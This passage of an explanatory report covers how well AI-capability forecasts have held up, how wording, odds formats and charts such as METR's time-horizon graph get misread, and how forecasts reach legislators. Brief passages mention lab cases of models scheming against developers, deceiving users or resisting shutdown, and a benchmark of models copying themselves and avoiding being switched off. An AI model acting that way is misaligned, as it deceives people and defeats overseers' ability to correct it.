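where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

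The formula rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

If the Olympiad question is treated as a yes/no question, the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, where lower is better. Both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If no system had won gold, the superforecasters would have come out ahead, with 0.0005 against 0.007. A forecast of 2.3% has a better expected score than one of 8.6% whenever the true chance is below about 5.5%, and a single contest isn't enough to tell whether it was, so this question can't rank the two groups.

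The four questions provide more evidence than one would, but less than four independent questions, because progress in language models drove all four outcomes. Anyone who misjudged that progress would tend to miss on every question. The table is good evidence that both groups expected too little from AI in 2022, but weaker evidence that the specialists have a lasting advantage.

The climate questions give another reason for caution about the specialists, who again expected more progress than the superforecasters but this time were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.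 Some of the specialists' advantage on AI may therefore come from a tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

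However, individual participants of either kind did no better than two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the result was still at best slightly better than assuming no change and no better than extending the trend.

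The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust. But for each long-term risk they examined, the correlation between a participant's short-term accuracy and the probability that participant gave to the risk was close to zero, so the results favoured neither the people who feared an AI catastrophe nor those who dismissed it. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

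### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores more accurately in a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. AI Digest asked 421 people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
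| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers most of these medians close, except the one for Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. It also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the best known score at the time was 66.3%. The gap between the forecast and the corrected score is nearly 13 points.

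Epoch AI's reviewer read the respondents' written explanations and guessed at two reasons the forecasts missed on Cybench. Some respondents said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, since a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at attacking computer systems, but the companies published their scores.

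The two exercises differ in too many ways to show that forecasters had learned from their mistakes. The forecasts for 2025 looked only a year ahead. Some respondents also had a better starting point because of new results from OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. And the respondents were an unusual group, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group would look well calibrated in a year of fast progress.

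Within the survey, though, people who expected such machines by 2030 did not forecast benchmarks more accurately than people who expected them later. Their forecasts were more aggressive and slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow one group of people over several years. Every month the institute collects forecasts from more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. Sarma and colleagues think the panel may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise, because the same people answer repeatedly.

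In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the early answers came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A minister who consults one expert therefore sees about half of the uncertainty at best, even if that expert gives an honest range.

Only a few of LEAP's questions have come due, so it is too early to judge the panel's overall accuracy. Early results again suggest that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of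 AI Research*.

The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a reader of that report pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though not always the same one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but by how much is much less certain.

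METR's chart allows another early check on the panel's forecasts. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

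*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews one person's predictions for the year, posted on that blog in mid-January, and shows the same error. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% horizon already seemed clearly too conservative. Measurements of that horizon are shaky, so the exact size of the error means little.

The panel has also raised its long-term expectations. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Repeated revisions in one direction would therefore suggest a bias, but one revision is too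 few to tell.

AI systems now compete with human forecasters, and predictions of when they would match the best ones differed widely. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up on its own test.

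A separate contest on Metaculus gave a similar but slightly less certain result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. However, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. Cowen's estimate now looks about right, while Silver's looks far too long.

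### Why forecasters expected too little on benchmarks

Missing information explains more of the underestimation than lack of effort, which explains little. Samotsvety's forecasters were well paid and also guessed too low. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about that time, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had not taken it into account. They later raised their forecasts.

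In a comment on Steinhardt's second review, a participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before it became public. Forecasters outside AI companies will tend to lag behind actual progress whenever the companies withhold finished results.

The way benchmark scores rise probably matters as well. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady improvement in a model tends to produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model starts at 2%, and the odds that it solves a typical problem grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, each year. It will score about 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89% in the following years. A straight line fitted to the first three scores (2%, 5% and 13%) would predict only about 23% for the fourth year, when the model actually scores 53%.

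This fits several of the misses. Scores on MATH, Cybench and OSWorld all started low and then rose above the forecasts. Near the top of the curve, forecasts should be too high instead, as they were on SWE-bench Verified. The best score there had already reached 72% by the time some respondents answered, and several argued that benchmarks climb quickly once they reach the steep part. Respondents expected 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The curve can't be the whole explanation, because the best MATH score rose from 7% to 50% in a single publication, a jump that a smooth curve drawn beforehand would also have missed.

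Another explanation is that companies train their models for the benchmarks they expect customers to judge them on, which probably does raise scores. However, respondents to the 2025 survey gave this as a reason to expect a very high score on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark in the survey that they overestimated.

### Benchmarks and the rest of the world

If benchmark scores rise because companies aim at them, they may rise without much else changing. An earlier set of forecasts seems to show this. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but did find differences by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research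 papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though by an amount consistent with no bias.

Prieto notes that these results fit the view that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but he gives several reasons to doubt it. The computing questions relied on a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT.

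Respondents to the 2025 survey, however, underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the better figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

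So even people who expected very fast progress underestimated how much customers would pay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks most of the survey supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Revenue measures only one part of usefulness, because a firm may pay for AI long before it gets more work done, and a worker may gain from a subscription that costs very little. The evidence that AI's wider economic effects lagged behind forecasts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that benchmark scores exceeded them.

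Public concern lagged behind the forecasts. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that many respondents simply picked a small round number. A few expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm the public.

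The survey's questions about danger are the closest to what a government would ask. OpenAI rates how much risk its models pose in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise in 2025. Their estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its system during the year, so that forecast can't be scored.

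The weapons forecast went wrong because respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. But these questions depended on a company's ratings of its own models, and a company may give a higher rating partly out of caution.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse outside benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. Better data would also help with a disagreement that benchmark scores can't settle. When Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared his views with Ege Erdil's, his median date for AGI was around 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think rising benchmark scores show about progress towards machines that can do people's jobs,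 so they could agree on next year's scores while their AGI forecasts still differed by decades.

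## How wording, numbers and charts change what is understood

Officials can misunderstand even an accurate forecast. Psychologists have measured such misunderstandings for decades, mostly in intelligence work, climate science, medicine and weather forecasting.

### Words for probabilities

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was partly responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that someone at the State Department asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

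Kent proposed a fixed numerical range for each phrase. "Probable" would stand for 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" one below 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the scale by showing them sentences from the panel's reports and asking what probabilities the panel meant. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), which covered 24 countries and 17 languages, readers consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. They put "very likely" too low and "very unlikely" too high. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

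The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies' tests "could not rule out" that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. This phrase would be hard to place on a probability scale, because it describes the limits of a test and sets no minimum. A company could truthfully use it whether it thought the chance was 2% or 60%. A minister may take it to mean that the models would probably help novices, while a sceptic may take it to mean that the tests found nothing.

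Numbers are less ambiguous, but people still disagree about which ones are large. Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gives an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A podcast host asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, and then gave a figure of about 15%. The specialists in the Institute's 2022 tournament had put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined at 6%.

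### How the question changes the answer

The Institute also asked several hundred members of the public the tournament's extinction questions. Their answers, given as percentages, fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. The Institute then showed the same people eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, with their true probabilities, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X".

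| Extinction by 2100 | First median answer | Second median answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If a government set its budget for preventing extinction by multiplying the probability of extinction by the loss, the first set of answers would justify spending 2% to 5% of that loss, and the second would justify less than a hundred-thousandth of a percent.

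The Forecasting Research Institute changed two things at once, giving respondents a new format and a list of very small probabilities as examples. The 750,000-fold difference in forecasts, which people often cite as proof of the effect of wording, could therefore have come from either change or both. In the comments on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader attributed the difference to the format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" may therefore pick 0.1% in one format and one in many millions in the other. Another reader suspected the examples. They agreed that an experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the format and the examples independently.

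A follow-up gives some support to the second reader. When the Institute removed the smallest probabilities from its list, several respondents chose the smallest one that remained. They may have used "1 in 15 million" only to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything could be, not as an estimate of its probability.

Examples can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure, which Karger put at around 1 in 50,000. He stressed that he did not yet know whether such examples would make estimates higher and more accurate on average.

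The Institute did not put the second version of the question to the specialists and superforecasters, so we don't know how they would have responded. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, since most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous, and wondered whether a median of 2% might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had asked for odds. Until someone runs the experiment, ministers should be wary of any precise figure for extinction risk, including reassuringly low ones.

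Questions about dates have a similar problem, because a survey can ask either how likely an event is by a given year or by what year it reaches a given probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, gave each respondent one version or the other. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both. For example, a person who names 2045 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance should also say 50% when asked about 2045.

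AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, found that respondents gave later forecasts when asked how likely a milestone was by a fixed year than when asked in which year it would reach a fixed probability. Its headline dates combine both sets of answers, so they depend partly on how the questions were framed, which readers of the headline don't see.

### When a share of votes became a probability

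In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels good enough to win prizes, do years of research in days or weeks, and outcompete any human software engineer.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the Institute's announcement with the questionnaire. The questionnaire described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. Respondents were predicting shares of votes, but the Institute reported their answers as probabilities.

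The share of a panel expected to call AI progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose one expert is certain that AI will progress moderately and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both can give 23% as the expected share, the second by averaging over the two cases, but only the second thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

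Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents had no scenario in which progress nearly stopped. Bouchard thought the omission would make substantial progress look like the minimum and pull their forecasts upwards.

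Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that "best match" also covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists had said AI could already do what the slow scenario described. He agreed to add the words "best matching" to the results but defended calling them probabilities. Forecasting researchers sometimes ask people to predict one another's answers so that the organiser can reward accuracy even when the actual outcome is unclear.

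His defence explains why the Institute asked the question this way, but the answers are still not probabilities. By early December, after another critic had pressed the point, the Institute had changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches what the experts were asked, but few politicians would quote it. The objection to the scenarios is harder to settle, because nobody can tell how much they influenced the answers without trying a different set on similar people.

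### What a median leaves out

Many forecasts reach the public as a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two invented forecasts below use the same definition of AGI and have the same median.

| AGI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 2% |
| 2031 | 35% | 15% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 62% | 90% |
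| 2060 | 80% | 99% |

A newspaper could report either forecast as "AGI expected in 2035". An official who reads this may think she has nine years. If she starts a programme in January 2027 that takes two years to set up, forecaster A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AGI will arrive before the programme is ready. Forecaster B puts that chance at one in fifty.

The headline also omits Forecaster A's 20% chance that AGI will not exist by 2060. Someone campaigning for a new law could quote the 20% for 2028, and an opponent could quote the 20% for after 2060. Both would be quoting the same forecast accurately, but their audiences might not realize it.

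The range reported for a panel can also confuse readers. Readers of the tournament results noticed that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median extinction risk was surprisingly narrow, with an upper bound only twice the lower. The interval measured how precisely the Institute had estimated the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far apart their answers were. A larger panel would make the interval narrower even if its members knew no more about the future.

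### How a condition drops out

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. AI Impacts, for instance, tells its respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. To find the overall probability, a planner has to put the possibility of disruption back in:

P(AGI) = P(AGI | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(AGI | disruption) × P(disruption).

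If the chance of AGI by some date is 50% without disruption and 10% with it, and disruption has a 20% chance, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42%. The correction from 50% to 42% is small, but it grows with the chance of disruptions such as a war or a long chip shortage, which a defence ministry in particular has to consider.

Dropping the condition from a forecast can mislead readers more when the condition is unlikely to be met. Karger described a project in which sceptics of AI risk considered what might change their minds. They put the risk at 0.1% and said they would raise it to 1% if, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they saw only about a 1% chance of the evaluator reaching that conclusion. Reporting that "even sceptics see a 1% risk" would therefore overstate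 their estimate tenfold.

The sceptics' full answer is useful to a government because it specifies an event to watch for and how much that event should matter. Officials could agree in advance what to do if an evaluator reached that conclusion, without first deciding how worried to be today.

Readers can also overlook a condition that a researcher never stated as a formal assumption. METR's original paper on time horizons extended its trend and found that AI would reach a horizon of one working month by about 2030, on tasks mostly from software and research. If the result carried over to other remote work, AI would be ready to automate much of the economy. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, many readers took the paper to be predicting that AI would reach this point within five years. They had overlooked the condition, and METR had made no such prediction.

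### Reading a steep curve

METR's trend is exponential, and people are bad at judging exponential growth by eye. Wagenaar and Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), asked people to extend rapidly growing series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

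Readers could make the same error with METR's numbers. Suppose a model's horizon has doubled from 160 minutes to 320 in 131 days. A reader who expects another 160 minutes every 131 days will predict a horizon of about 20 hours after two years, while continued doubling would give about 250 hours. A legislator who accepts the measurement and even the trend may therefore still expect far too small a change.

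A logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same height, which makes the doublings easy to see. If METR's chart ran from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes at the bottom to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the top, Claude Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes, would be about 85% of the way up a logarithmic axis but only 44% of the way up a linear one. The latest step therefore looks like a sudden leap on a linear axis but routine on a logarithmic one.

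Many readers cannot read the logarithmic version, however. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) tested this with graphs of COVID-19 deaths. About 84% of the people who saw a linear axis answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. If a researcher shows a committee only the logarithmic chart, many members will probably misread it.

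It is a mistake to assume that a curve will keep rising because it has risen so far, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first. METR considered fitting a curve that levels off but found no sign of slowing in the data. It warns that when only the early part of such a curve is available, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A minister therefore cannot learn from the chart when growth will stop, but that is a poor reason to assume that it will stop soon.

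### Misreadings of METR's chart

MIT Technology Review has called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares it to a Rorschach test. Technology enthusiasts have used it to argue that AGI is close, and people worried about safety have used it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

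The hours on the vertical axis are the time a skilled person would need to do a task. The most basic misreading is that an AI system with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a skilled person would. Adding up short jobs also doesn't lengthen a horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

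Readers also tend to assume that a system with a long time horizon on software tasks can do any easier task. The January note on the method's limits, by a main contributor to the original METR study, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The same researcher sees little point in caring whether a new model scores 10% or 20% above the previous best, although a new record is the kind of result that makes news.

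Readers can also mistake a doubling of the time horizon for a doubling of the work AI can take over. A METR researcher points out that a better model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways. If a person used to step in ten times for ten minutes each and now steps in five times for 25 minutes each, the total time spent helping has risen from 100 minutes to 125.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends on who checks the results. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasts a developer, who can run the agent, keep the good results and discard the rest, with a company that sends the output straight to customers and needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. The developer and the company can reasonably disagree about whether the same point on the chart shows a revolution.

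Some critics blame METR more than its readers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the chart is influential because it looks rigorous and fits a story people already believed. It acknowledges that METR has been open about how unrealistic the tasks are. METR also describes the people it times, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

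This openness helps only those who read beyond the chart, because METR explains most of the limits in an FAQ and separate posts, which a journalist or lobbyist can leave out when copying the chart. The notice about measurements above 16 hours is on the chart itself, so it is more likely to be copied too. None of these accounts includes a count of how many readers misunderstand the chart, so they don't show whether legislators do so more often than journalists or investors.

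### Formats that tests support

Budescu's results support writing the number next to the word every time, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". A table of definitions at the front of a report is a poor substitute, because readers do not keep the definitions in mind as they read.

The choice between percentages and frequencies is less clear. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100", though all three are equal. It recommends giving a probability in more than one format, such as "a 5% chance, meaning 5 out of every 100". Frequencies may be clearer for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Risks are easier to compare when the second number stays the same, as in "2 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000" rather than "1 in 500 and 1 in 200".

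*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments in which ordinary users made better decisions about the weather and trusted forecasts more when they received well-calibrated probabilities. This is evidence against the common advice to give politicians a single confident answer, though AI forecasters, unlike weather forecasters, can't show their accuracy every day. One study in the review found that people understood percentages better than frequencies, contrary to earlier research. Another series of experiments found that the format mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make.

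The official with the two-year programme needs a forecast that gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2028, when the programme would be ready. Forecaster A could tell her: "There is a 20% chance, or 20 in 100, that AI will match people at most intellectual work by the end of 2028. That assumes no war or new law interrupts research. I also think there is a 20% chance that it will not happen by 2060."

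## How forecasts reach lawmakers and officials

Forecaster A's three sentences can help the official only if they reach her, and many officials feel unready to judge such advice. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). They found that 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to look for forecasts.

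Researchers and campaigners take forecasts to lawmakers and officials through private briefings, hearings, synthesis reports, government testing institutes and open letters. The forecasts that reach them often lack the original date and probability.

### An experiment on 7,300 offices

Outsiders without contacts usually begin with an email. To test which kinds of email get a response, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They published the results in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023).

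Each office received one of six emails at random. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls that only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and international competition and the other stressed ethics. According to Schiff and Schiff, the stories covered topics such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

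The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted link clicks, registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

These are relative increases. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails, for example, 64 would have responded to the expert information and 67 to the stories. The Schiffs treat the two as equally effective. The result surprised them because people in AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

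Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which most need outside information, may therefore be the hardest to reach by email.

A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to see more. The legislator may not have read the page, understood it or believed it, and a sceptic looking for mistakes might click as readily as someone who was persuaded. The Schiffs did not measure votes. The examples they give are also about things that had already happened or were under way, so the experiment provides little evidence of how legislators respond to a forecast. It took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators can have had settled views on AI.

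The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring votes. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each member four, chosen at random, so about 19 members heard about each bill. He could then compare their positions on it with those of the other members. According to the Niskanen Center, legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do.

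If the same holds for AI, a researcher who briefs one respected committee member may influence other legislators she never meets. But the legislators in Zelizer's study had to take a position on those bills anyway, and he worked for a caucus inside the legislature. Capability forecasts often come from people the legislators don't know and aren't tied to a bill.

### ControlAI's meetings in the UK Parliament

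The most detailed public account of private briefings on AI comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the meetings she held as the group's policy adviser between late 2024 and May 2025. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, extends the account to February 2026, by which time she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff alone. In her sample, 42% were members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% sat in the House of Lords, and 22% came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

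ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it sent cold emails and repeated reminders. A briefing lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two of its staff. García Martínez opened by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it, because she thought a stranger from a campaign group lacked the authority to argue that AI could cause human extinction. Then she explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully explain what results. She also used laboratory examples of models scheming against their developers, comparisons with the safety rules for bridges and medicines, opinion polls, and newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep.

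Her listeners began with little knowledge of AI. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the earlier account were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chatbot occasionally for tasks such as drafting a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituency work, and some members of the Lords had none. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

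Some asked whether chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others saw little hope of controlling advanced AI, since governments had failed to remove suicide videos from the internet. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation halfway through to ask what he or she could do about it. García Martínez has since tried to suggest a next step earlier in meetings.

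She also advises giving parliamentarians arguments they can repeat in their own words, since constituents and colleagues will ask why they signed. She recommends giving every party the same message, and found that a parliamentarian's background affected a meeting more than their party did. She considers it more important to admit the limits of one's expertise than to sound confident, because people in Parliament are used to confident lobbyists.

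Academics may get much less time. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how an Oxford team spent months preparing to explain Britain's access to frontier AI in under five minutes. Few conversations followed the script. Some visitors knew the subject in detail and others were new to it, and their questions ranged from national security to skills.

### What the signatures show

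ControlAI ended its briefings by asking parliamentarians to support a public statement. Staff and MPs who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed, and by February 2026 the total was over 100. The first ten were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruitment sped up.

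García Martínez is an advocate describing her own work, and most of her explanation for why it worked rests on her impressions of the meetings. She knows that politicians are polite, so she counts signatures instead of compliments. The signatures are public, so they are good evidence that the early advice about "extinction" was wrong. They are weaker evidence that the briefings worked, because the people who accepted a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the emails, and there was no comparison group. She also gives some of the credit to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

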